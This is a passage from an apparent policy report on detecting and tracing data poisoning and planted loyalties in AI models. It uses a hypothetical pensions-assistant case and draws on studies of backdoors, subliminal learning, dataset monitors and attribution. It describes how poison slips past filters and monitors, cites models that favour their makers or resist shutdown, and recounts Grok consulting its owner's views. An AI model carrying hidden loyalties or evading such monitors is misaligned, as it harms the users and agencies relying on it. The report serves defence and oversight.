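The table gives shares of tokens for pretraining and shares of samples for fine-tuning. Except in the first row and the two fine-tuning rows with ranges or thresholds, these are the amounts researchers tested, and smaller amounts might also work.

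| Behaviour | Stage and model size | Poisoned data | Share of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining, 600 million to 13 billion weights | 250 documents; 100 failed | 0.0035% to 0.00016% | Worked at every size; post-training not tested |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining, 600 million to 7 billion | About 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Survived post-training |
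| Preference for a product or false claim (Zhang and colleagues) | Pretraining, 600 million to 7 billion | About 100 million tokens | 0.1% | Survived post-training |
| Preference for a company (Graf and colleagues) | Pretraining, 1.3 billion | About 520,000 tokens | 0.001% | Mostly faded after fine-tuning |
| Secret response absent from the data (Bouaziz and colleagues) | Pretraining | Count not given | Under 0.005% | Model learned the response |
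| Harmful command after a rare string (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, 4 billion | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% of requests, in 32 attempts each |
| Harmful command after an ordinary file path (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, 4 billion | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% | 92.7% of requests, in 32 attempts each |
| Switch to German after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 samples | 5–9% of 1,000 samples; 0.05–0.09% of 100,000 | Over 80% success |
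| Fixed phrase praising a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | Fine-tuning, 7 billion | Under 900 samples | Not given | 100% success |
| Narrow loyalty to a politician (Lamerton and Roger) | Fine-tuning, 7 billion | 60,237 conversations, including refusals | 3.125% in the most diluted test, with about 48,000 poisoned exposures | 69.5% success with the full set; 55.5% in the most diluted test |
| Loyalty that plans for itself | Any | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

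## Whether inspecting the recorded data finds the poison

Suppose the pensions vendor's log is complete and accurate, and it includes the engineer's 250 poisoned letters with valid hashes. An agency inspector has access to every entry and a few weeks to search. The inspector's chances of finding the letters depend on how much clean data the log contains and whether poisoned letters look different from clean ones.

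### Reading a random sample

The simplest inspection is to draw items at random and read them. If a share *f* of the items is poisoned, one draw is clean with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* draws are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned item is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* has to be about 3/*f* when *f* is small. If 250 of the 10 billion documents in the pretraining corpus are poisoned, that is one in 40 million, so the inspector needs about 120 million samples. If the same 250 are among 100,000 fine-tuning letters, about 1,200 samples are enough. The last row of the table adds about 60,000 conversations to the vendor's letters, roughly the number Lamerton and Roger used to plant a loyalty.

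| Data | Poisoned items | Samples for a 95 per cent chance | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion web documents | 250 | 120 million | 6 million hours |
| 100,000 fine-tuning letters | 250 | 1,200 | 60 hours |
| 160,000 fine-tuning examples | 60,000 | 7 | 21 minutes |

The web corpus would occupy more than 3,000 full-time readers for a year. The letters would take one person a week and a half.

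China's rules require people to check 4,000 random items. In the web corpus, that sample has a 0.01 per cent chance of including a poisoned document. In the fine-tuning set the chance is above 99.99 per cent, and the checkers would draw about ten of the engineer's letters. The set would still pass, because ten bad items in 4,000 is 0.25 per cent and the rules allow 4 per cent. The automated check covers a tenth of the corpus, so it would process about 25 of the poisoned web documents. The corpus could pass even if the check flagged them all, because 20 million failures in a billion are allowed. An agency that adopted China's sampling quota would need to replace the pass mark with an investigation of every suspicious item.

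These figures assume the inspector recognises a poisoned item on sight. A letter that explains the benefit rules correctly and then mentions one firm's annuity may look like good service. If the inspector recognises only one such letter in ten, the sample must be ten times larger, which means 12,000 letters and 600 hours to inspect them.

### Scanning everything

A vendor can afford to have a dataset monitor read every item instead of a sample. A language model does roughly two calculations per weight to read a token, while training takes about six. A monitor with 10 billion weights could therefore read all 15 trillion tokens of the pensions corpus using about a third of one per cent of the computing that trained the trillion-weight model.

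False alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose the monitor catches 200 of the 250 poisoned items and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms among the letters, so two thirds of the flagged letters would be poisoned and a person could read them all in 15 hours. In the web corpus it would raise ten million false alarms, and only one flagged document in 50,000 would be poisoned. For half the flagged web documents to be poisoned, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one clean document in 50 million.

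The vendor can instead delete the ten million flagged documents without reading them and lose only 0.1 per cent of its text. That would protect the model, but nobody would know that an attack had taken place, so whoever planted the documents could try again.

Deletion discards far more clean data if the false-alarm rate is much higher, as it was in at least one recent test. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for poisoned pairs of images and captions. When applied to collections with no poison, it removed 5 to 10 per cent of the data from single-source collections and 20 per cent from mixed-source ones. Captioned images differ from web text, but a web corpus is also very mixed, and 20 per cent of the pensions corpus is two billion documents. The losses might also fall unevenly. A filter that tended to remove angry complaints about pension firms would tilt the model in the firms' favour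 even without an attacker.

An attacker can compensate for a filter by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter removes a share *r* of them, an attacker who needs *m* of them to get through has to plant *m*/(1 − *r*). Banerjee and Aarne consider an attacker who needs 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, to get past a filter that catches 99.9 per cent. The attacker must then plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. For a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029 per cent of the corpus.

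The arithmetic is correct, apart from some imprecision in the starting figure. The 250 documents in the original experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, which would make the total 420 million. The assumptions are less reliable. The example applies the count of 250, which comes from models with at most 13 billion weights, to a model almost 400 times larger. It also assumes that the filter never removes a clean document, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic.

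They use the tiny percentage to show how accurate a filter has to be. But the same numbers are fairly encouraging for the defender, because the attacker now has to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250. An engineer could not hide 250,000 letters in a set of 100,000. Graf and colleagues estimate that someone posting comments on other people's websites already had to try between 100,000 and a million pages. That person would now have to try up to a billion.

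Another reason to keep the rejected pages is that an inspector could detect the attack from them. They would include nearly all of the 250,000 planted documents, along with the ten million false alarms, so about one rejected page in 41 would be poisoned. An inspector who read 120 of them at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned page.

A real filter is more likely to catch one kind of poison almost every time and miss another kind completely than to miss documents at random. An attacker who can test samples against the filter will plant only the kind it misses, so 250 documents are enough again.

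### What monitors and filters have caught

The most relevant test of a monitor comes from Lamerton and Roger, who planted a loyalty to a politician in a model and checked whether anyone reading the training data would have noticed. They mixed poisoned conversations with real users' chats in three different proportions and drew 100 random samples from each mix. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated how concerning each sample was as training data on a scale from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

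In the table, the expected number of poisoned samples is simply the share times 100. The other figures are from Lamerton and Roger.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned samples expected in 100 | Samples rated 5 | Poisoned among those | Clean among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Lamerton and Roger found that the monitor's precision, the fraction of flagged samples that were poisoned, fell from 71 to 60 to 33 per cent. The fall may reflect the smaller amount of poison in the data rather than a worse monitor, since the monitor wrongly gave the top rating to two clean samples each time.

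Precision does not measure how many poisoned samples the monitor missed. Judging by the expected numbers, it gave the top rating to between a third and a half of them. Some of the misses may be excusable, because the original training set included conversations in which the model properly refuses, which would look harmless to anyone. All of these rates are rough because the whole test had only 15 flagged samples.

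Even so, we can use the rates to guess how well such a monitor would work for the pensions vendor. If it flagged 2 per cent of clean items and 40 per cent of poisoned ones, it would flag about 2,000 clean letters and 100 of the engineer's among the 100,000. An inspector who read flagged letters at random would need to read about 60 for a 95 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one, compared with 1,200 without the monitor. At the same rates, the monitor would flag 200 million clean documents and 100 poisoned ones in the web corpus. The lowest share of poisoned data that Lamerton and Roger tested was more than a million times higher than 250 documents in 10 billion, so their result is no evidence that monitoring works on web text.

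Their poison was also easy to recognise because the model in the harmful conversations encouraged extreme action on a politician's behalf, which almost any reader would find alarming. A recommendation for an annuity would probably score 1. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade dataset monitoring.

The filters that developers already apply to web text do little to find poison, because they check the text's form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned examples and their clean originals through public filters. The shares of poisoned and clean examples that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. Graf and colleagues likewise found that pages passed filtering about as often with planted comments as with real ones.

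*Anti-AI in the Wild* also examined Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds made-up facts and faulty code to crawlers to try to spoil AI models. Human annotators found at least one error in 68 per cent of sampled outputs. But its code passed a public code filter 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 per cent for ordinary GitHub code. Six language models given the same instructions as the annotators showed only slight to moderate agreement with the human labels.

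Inspecting fine-tuning data does not work much better when the poison resembles ordinary examples. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tried two standard filters, one that looks for unnatural text and one that looks for examples the model finds hard to learn. Both caught few of the poisoned examples, even when allowed to flag 5 per cent of the clean ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge in various configurations, and most configurations found no poisoned examples. Banerjee and Aarne cite poisoned data that got past an AI judge even after researchers had told it what to look for.

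A vendor's statement that it has filtered its data for poison is therefore worth little without test results. The agency should ask which kinds of poison the vendor tested the filter on, what share of the poison it caught, and how much clean data it removed.

### When there is nothing to see in the text

In subliminal learning, training text that contains nothing suspicious can still pass on a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal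 than it had before the fine-tuning.

The usual explanation is that the two models start from the same weights. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting point. The student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's output on some text, and its weights change by Δ. For a simple squared-error measure, and to a first approximation:

Δ · δ = η‖*J*δ‖²

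*J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights, and η is the size of the step. The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it a little closer, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a model that starts from different weights.

An inspector can therefore learn of a possible problem from the record of which model wrote the data, even when the text shows no sign of it. The model's name and version are not enough, though. The teacher in the experiment was an ordinary model with one extra instruction, to love cats, so its name and weights would match those of a clean model, and only the full prompt would show the difference.

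Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues, who call subliminal learning a fragile artefact, found it only when they trained adapters, the small sets of added weights, not when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. In one test, a student named wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before it was trained. After it learned to prefer them, it named them in 50.4 per cent when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the instructions. But a vendor might well keep the same standing instructions in training and in use, so a pensions assistant could meet that condition by default.

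Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect by fine-tuning a whole model, although a much smaller one with 160 million weights. They also found that teacher and student don't have to share a base model. When both came from the same small model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than every control student, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14 per cent did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover many topics.

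Banerjee and Aarne's claim that subliminal learning works only between models from the same base is therefore too strong. A shared base indicates higher risk, but data from a model with a different base may still be poisoned. An agency might ask the vendor to avoid training on its own model's outputs where possible, and to treat data written midway through training with the extra caution Forethought recommends.

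Tang and colleagues also tested a set-up in which the student writes all the training text itself. The teacher only supplies its probabilities for each next word, and the student learns to match them. The teacher's preferences passed to the student more consistently this way, and with less training. An inspector reading the text would see only the student's own words. They could find the connection to the teacher in the log only if it recorded which model supplied the probabilities as well as which one wrote the text.

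Sometimes the effect of a dataset surprises even the people who made it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a set of business-skills examples used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues automated the search for such cases and collected 6,575 small datasets, each with about 150 questions and answers. Many look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions with no hint of distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

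They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read examples from some of these datasets and pick, from a list of eight behaviours, one that the data would cause. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. A leading AI model scored 86 per cent on the same task.

That score somewhat overstates the model's ability. When the model missed the behaviour that a dataset was designed to cause, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets in the study also caused. Someone who gave that answer every time would probably have scored higher than the researchers. If only the intended behaviour counts, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. The model was therefore better than the researchers, but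 far from reliable. Across the whole collection, three AI auditors all picked the wrong behaviour for 20 per cent of the datasets. Like the researchers and the model, they chose from a list of eight behaviours, which the agency's inspector would not have.

These datasets are a hard test, since Ye and colleagues selected them partly for being difficult to predict. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. They also trained models on each dataset alone, so 150 such examples mixed into 100,000 letters might have no noticeable effect.

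Besides reading a new batch of data, a vendor could train a small model on it to see what changes. Ye and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the side effects in a model with 1.7 billion weights also appeared in all five of the other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion. For the datasets that fooled every auditor, the figure was 53 per cent. A trial run would therefore give some warning where reading fails, if somebody thought to test for the right behaviour.

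### Inspecting pretraining data

For pretraining data, an agency should assume that inspection will not find 250 well-made poisoned documents. Finding them by reading at random would take thousands of people, and a monitor would raise so many false alarms that the real poison would be hard to pick out. Filtering is still worthwhile because it forces attackers to plant more documents or work harder on each one, and the vendor can delete what the filter flags without serious loss.

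Searching by origin works far better when the searcher already knows which source to look for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* describes a search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public web corpus, for the known address of a website that generates endless nonsense to trap crawlers. The search found one page. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence, so the form of the text would not have singled it out. The page's capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second.

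The agency's inspection budget for pretraining is therefore better spent on following leads than on paying people to read through the data. The agency could repeat searches like the one for the 150 sites whenever a new list arrives. Inspectors could also check the rejected pages for clusters, such as hundreds of new sites that all praise the same firm. An attacker who spreads 250 documents over 250 unrelated and unsuspected sites would escape both checks.

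### Inspecting post-training data

Fine-tuning data is small enough to inspect properly. For the pensions assistant, a sensible programme would run a monitor over all 100,000 letters and have a person read every letter it flags, plus another 1,200 drawn at random in case the monitor misses some kinds of poison. If the monitor flagged 2 per cent, reading both sets would take about 160 hours. This would probably expose crude poison, such as letters that insult claimants or contain a strange password.

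To find subtle favouritism, inspectors have to count letters as well as read them. Suppose 2,000 of the honest letters mention a private pension firm, split evenly among ten firms, or about 200 each. The engineer's 250 letters would raise one firm's total to 450. No single letter would look wrong, but a count would show that firm far ahead of the others, and the log would show who added the extra letters. The same count is useless on the open web, where a large firm may appear on a million pages and 250 more would make no visible difference.

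Some post-training data is large. The vendor's 100 million reinforcement-learning attempts, at 20,000 tokens each, total two trillion tokens, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag 100,000 attempts. But the reward settings fill only a few files, so the inspector should start there and read every line for a hidden bonus.

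## Tracing a discovered behaviour back through the record

If inspectors miss the engineer's 250 letters, the agency may still find them after release. Suppose a caseworker notices eight months later that the assistant's letters to widows keep recommending the same private pension firm. Investigators can then search the training data for that firm instead of for anything odd. Banerjee and Aarne expect such a targeted search to be easier than filtering out poison in advance, but they list reliable retrieval of the responsible samples as an open problem.

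### Why the vendor has to keep the data

If the vendor deleted the letters after training and kept only their hashes, investigators could still confirm that a letter they already had was in the data. But they couldn't search the hashes for the firm's name, so they could find an unknown letter only by guessing its exact text.

Downloading web pages again is a poor substitute for stored copies, since pages change and an attacker can take down planted text after the crawl. The fine-tuning letters were never public. The contract should therefore require the vendor to keep the text itself for as long as any agency uses the model or one derived from it.

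### Searching for the text

With the letters on disk, investigators can search them for the firm's name and see who added each one. That would probably solve this case in an afternoon. The web corpus is too large to scan for every question, so it needs an index.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool that compares a model's answer with all of its training data, which for one OLMo 2 model is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase such as "a widow should consider" are next to each other. A computer can find them in about 42 steps because each step halves the part of the list left to search.

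The tool finds the longest passages in each answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or contain uncommon words, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds on one machine with 40 TB of fast disks. At the same ratio of disk space to training data, the pensions corpus would need about 130 TB.

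Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A phrase such as "we are sorry for your loss" might match thousands of letters that have nothing to do with the favouritism. OLMoTrace can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* reports a test on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other documents shared.

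Text search would not help trace a backdoor like the one in *Winter Soldier*, where neither the secret prompt nor the response appeared in the training data.

### Estimating which samples mattered

Data attribution estimates how much each training sample contributed to an output. The direct method is to remove a sample, retrain the model and see what changes, but that takes a training run for every sample. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate how removing a sample would change the output.

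Some tracing methods compare the gradient of a suspicious output with the gradients of texts in the training data. A text's gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the model more likely to write that text. In a model with only two weights, for example, the suspicious output might have the gradient (3, 1), while two letters in the training data, A and B, have the gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Each letter's score is found by multiplying its numbers by the matching numbers for the output and adding the results. Letter A scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and letter B scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. These scores mean that training on A pushed the model towards the suspicious output, while training on B pushed it slightly away.

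The full formula adds a correction:

influence = *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(sample)

Here *g* is a gradient and *H* measures how sharply the training error curves in each direction. Removing a sample moves the weights less in directions where the error curves sharply, so *H*⁻¹ reduces those directions' share of the score. For a model with a trillion weights, *H* would have a trillion rows and columns, so every practical method approximates it.

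FG-Trac, the logging system from Chen and colleagues, computes simpler scores of this kind at selected checkpoints and adds them up. The computation required grows with the number of samples, checkpoints and weights. Computing a sample's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it, so scoring the 100,000 pension letters at ten checkpoints would take about as much as ten passes of fine-tuning. Scoring the web corpus the same way would take about as much as ten pretraining runs.

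*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes a method that avoids computing a gradient for each sample. It trains one copy of the model to make the suspicious output more likely and another to make it less likely, then ranks the training samples by how much the two copies differ in predicting them. Running both copies over the pensions corpus would still take about two thirds of the computation used for pretraining.

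Attribution has worked very well in at least one test on fine-tuning data. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 250 poisoned samples into a set of 5,000 and fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights on it. Their method compares each sample with the suspicious output, using the model's internal state and the change in that state needed to produce the answer. In a search for a backdoor, more than 99 per cent of the 250 top-ranked samples were poisoned. Older methods achieved 4 to 8 per cent, and picking at random would have given 5 per cent.

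The pensions investigators would have a harder job. Their 250 letters make up 0.25 per cent of the set instead of 5 per cent. Li and colleagues also started from outputs that the backdoor had produced, and someone who knows the trigger can probably find the samples by searching for it. They did not test attribution on a mild preference with no fixed phrase, where it would be most useful.

Results for pretraining are weaker. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one without the sentences that expressed a particular grammatical rule or fact, so they knew which sentences the attribution methods should find. For the easiest rule, up to 86 per cent of the ten top-ranked sentences were the right kind. For another rule, the best figure was 30 per cent, although an ordinary keyword ranking got every one right. For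 facts, the attribution methods reached at most 35 per cent.

Many of the apparent mistakes were related to the target. When the researchers asked about a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, 66 per cent of the top sentences for one model mentioned only one of the two names. The model may really have learned from these sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that linked the names, the share of well-supported facts that the model knew fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. Deleting every letter that praises the pension firm might likewise leave some of the preference in place.

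Influence functions also estimate the effect of removing one sample at a time. If the vendor removed one of the engineer's letters, the model would still learn the preference from the other 249, so each letter might get a low score. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research on group effects that these estimates miss, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing samples. A high score is a good reason to read a letter, but it isn't proof against its writer.

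An older approach removes samples in groups. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts from a single wrong answer by a poisoned model. It sorts the training samples into clusters by their effect on the model's weights, then makes the model approximately forget one cluster. If the wrong answer persists, it rules that cluster out. It repeats this until only the responsible samples are left.

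Over 98 per cent of the samples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found nearly 97 per cent of the poisoned samples. Shan and colleagues also tried four ways of defeating the tool, and it withstood them. But they tested it on image and malware classifiers, which are far smaller than the pensions model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that many parties train together without pooling their data. Its method looks for the malicious contributor, whom an agency with a dishonest supplier would want to identify.

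To trace a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning, investigators need the model's stored attempts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer one nonsense word with another, first from ordinary examples and then through rewards. Retraining without the attempts that had strengthened this behaviour reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random attempts made no difference.

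### Comparing two versions

Investigators can also start from a version that behaved properly. Suppose the agency uses the assistant to compare reports on its regional directors, and version 4 is biased towards one director but version 3 was not. To measure this, investigators write 1,000 pairs of equally good reports and swap the names within each pair at random. Version 3 picks the report with that director's name 50 per cent of the time, and version 4 picks it 64 per cent of the time. Chance would rarely move the figure by more than three points.

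Before retraining anything, investigators should run the saved checkpoints through the same test that revealed the behaviour. If it first appears during reinforcement learning, they can start with the records from that stage, although earlier data may have made the model more likely to develop it.

The two training records differ in four places. For version 4, the vendor added news articles to pretraining, staff newsletters and sample appraisals to fine-tuning, and a grader for tone to reinforcement learning. The hashes of everything else match. The investigators retrain version 4 four times, leaving out a different addition each time. The table gives three invented sets of results.

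| Left out of version 4 | Newsletters are the only cause | Newsletters or grader would be enough | Newsletters and grader are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| News articles | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Staff newsletters | 50% | 64% | 50% |
| Sample appraisals | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Tone grader | 64% | 64% | 50% |
| Newsletters and grader | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If either the newsletters or the grader alone is enough to produce the preference, it will remain after each of the four single removals, and the investigators might wrongly conclude that none of the removed items contributed to it. If both are needed, removing the newsletters eliminates the preference from version 4, but an investigator who stopped there would keep a grader that could amplify some other preference in version 5.

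To rule out such combinations, the investigators would have to test all 16. Versions 3 and 4 already cover two, which leaves 14. With ten differences, they would have 1,022 left to test, and successive commercial models may well differ in dozens of ways.

The cost depends on which training stage is repeated. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, repeating the fine-tuning would cost less than $1,000, but the reinforcement learning that follows it would cost about $22 million and pretraining about $125 million. The four single removals would cost about $213 million, most of it to test the news articles. All 14 combinations would cost about $430 million if the vendor reused one base model trained without the articles. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so the investigators might have to repeat each run.

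A trial on a smaller model would cost far less, though it might not show the same effect. Investigators can test the grader without any retraining by giving it pairs of stored attempts that differ only in the director's name and comparing the scores.

OpenAI used a similar comparison to trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI then compared attempts at the same training tasks that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to give higher scores to attempts that mentioned them.

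The habit had also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced it, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many more mentions of goblins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The trace succeeded, and it depended on stored attempts, scores and text. But OpenAI had full access to its own model, and mentions of goblins are much easier to count than slightly generous appraisals.

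### Recalling the descendants

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command that removes the instruction. Such an instruction is a reasonable fix for goblins, but it would be a poor fix for a secret loyalty because the loyalty would still be in the weights.

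If the vendor has linked its records properly, investigators can follow them forward from version 4 to every model that used its weights, outputs or scores.

| Model | Connection with version 4 | Who uses it | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 5 | Started from its weights | Pensions agency, on trial | Suspend it and repeat the name test |
| Small assistant | Trained on its letters | Tax agency | Suspend it, test it and replace the letters |
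| Housing assistant | Version 4 graded its attempts | Housing ministry | Test it and regrade the attempts |
| Another company's model | Trained on answers bought from the vendor | Unknown | Warn the company |

The training record doesn't list customers, so the contract should also require the vendor to log which agencies received each version. Even then, the vendor can't recall a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have downloaded and modified them.

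A model connected to version 4 may not have the same preference, so the housing assistant may be fair. But if the behaviour has a hidden trigger, passing one test wouldn't rule it out. An agency that uses a connected model for sensitive decisions should therefore stop using it while the vendor investigates.

Withdrawing the model doesn't undo what it has already produced. *AI Integrity* opens with a scenario in which researchers discover a compromised coding agent nine months after release. By then it has written nearly all new code, and companies have to rebuild their systems because they can't tell which parts are safe. The pensions agency would have to find the widows who received biased letters, so it should record which model version drafted each letter.

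### When nobody planted anything

A trace can also fail because no planted sample exists. Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views may be such a case. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison 2025, *Grok*). Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts, then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

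The standing instructions that Grok disclosed called for sources representing all sides and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model had connected the fact that xAI built it with the fact that Musk owned xAI. xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

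If that explanation is right, the tracing methods would return little of use. A text search would find a huge number of true statements that Musk owned xAI. Attribution might rank some of them highly, but none would be poisoned data, and removing them all would leave the model unable to identify its maker. A comparison with an earlier version might identify the training that led Grok to search before answering, but that training would also be harmless by itself.

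Experiments on other models make the explanation plausible. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to match good and bad words with the names GPT and Gemini. When it was not told its identity, it favoured GPT in 53 per cent of its choices. Adding a line saying it was ChatGPT raised this to 94 per cent, and a line saying it was Gemini cut it to 0.2 per cent. Lehr and colleagues also found that models' preferences for companies and their chief executives followed the identity they were given. A single true sentence telling a model its identity can therefore bias it towards a company's chief executive without any poisoned data.

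None of this proves xAI's account. With a complete record, investigators could have tested it by looking for fine-tuning examples in which the model consulted Musk, or for a reward that favoured agreeing with him. Finding either would have contradicted the company, and the absence of both from a complete record would have been good evidence that nobody had deliberately trained the model to consult him. The Decoder noted that xAI had not even released a system card for the model at the time.

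### Behaviour that nobody notices

Investigators can trace a behaviour only after someone notices it. Users noticed Grok's behaviour because it displayed its searches, and they noticed the goblin references because the word was odd. A subtle preference can go unnoticed for a long time.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) needed a large experiment to find that some models favour the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories, using 25 types of question, and had other models score how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own makers than about other companies. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the most possible), xAI's models scored 0.15 and those of the other three scored between 0.04 and 0.08. The researchers found no such effect for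 models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

Finke and Casper could not tell why the models had this bias. A company might have intended it, or caused it by accident, for example by training on its employees' flattering internal writing. The models might also have developed it without either. These explanations call for different responses. A training record would help an agency choose between them, but only after someone had done the experiment. An agency that wants to use its records should therefore run tests like the name swap regularly, on every version, without waiting for a complaint.

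### Whether a permanent record deters insiders

A record might deter some attacks. An engineer who knows the log will always link their name to 250 letters has more to lose, and Banerjee and Aarne list criminal prosecution as the consequence for insiders who get caught.

The deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone notices the favouritism, a 50 per cent chance that investigators then trace it to the letters, and an 80 per cent chance that they can connect the letters with the engineer. The overall chance is 12 per cent. A perfect record could raise the last two figures to 100 per cent, but the overall chance would then be only 30 per cent, because the record doesn't make anyone more likely to notice the favouritism.

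Hospitals also log who opens a patient's file, partly to discourage snooping, but those logs can be stronger evidence of wrongdoing than training logs. If a nurse opens a neighbour's file without a medical reason, the log entry is itself strong evidence of wrongdoing. The engineer's entry would show only that they had added letters to the training data, which was their job. They could claim to have believed that the firm offered good value, or use a colleague's account to add the letters.

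An incident at xAI gives a little evidence about whether traceability prevents unapproved changes. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. A co-founder said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The company could evidently trace the change to a person, but this had not prevented it. One incident can't show how many other employees were deterred by traceability, and this employee may have seen nothing wrong with the change.

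The record is probably most effective at deterring ordinary staff, who have careers to protect. A foreign agent may plan to leave the country before anyone investigates, and an executive may expect to control the investigation. If the vendor's leaders can decide who reads the record and whom to blame, it may deter junior engineers more than the people with the most power to plant a loyalty.
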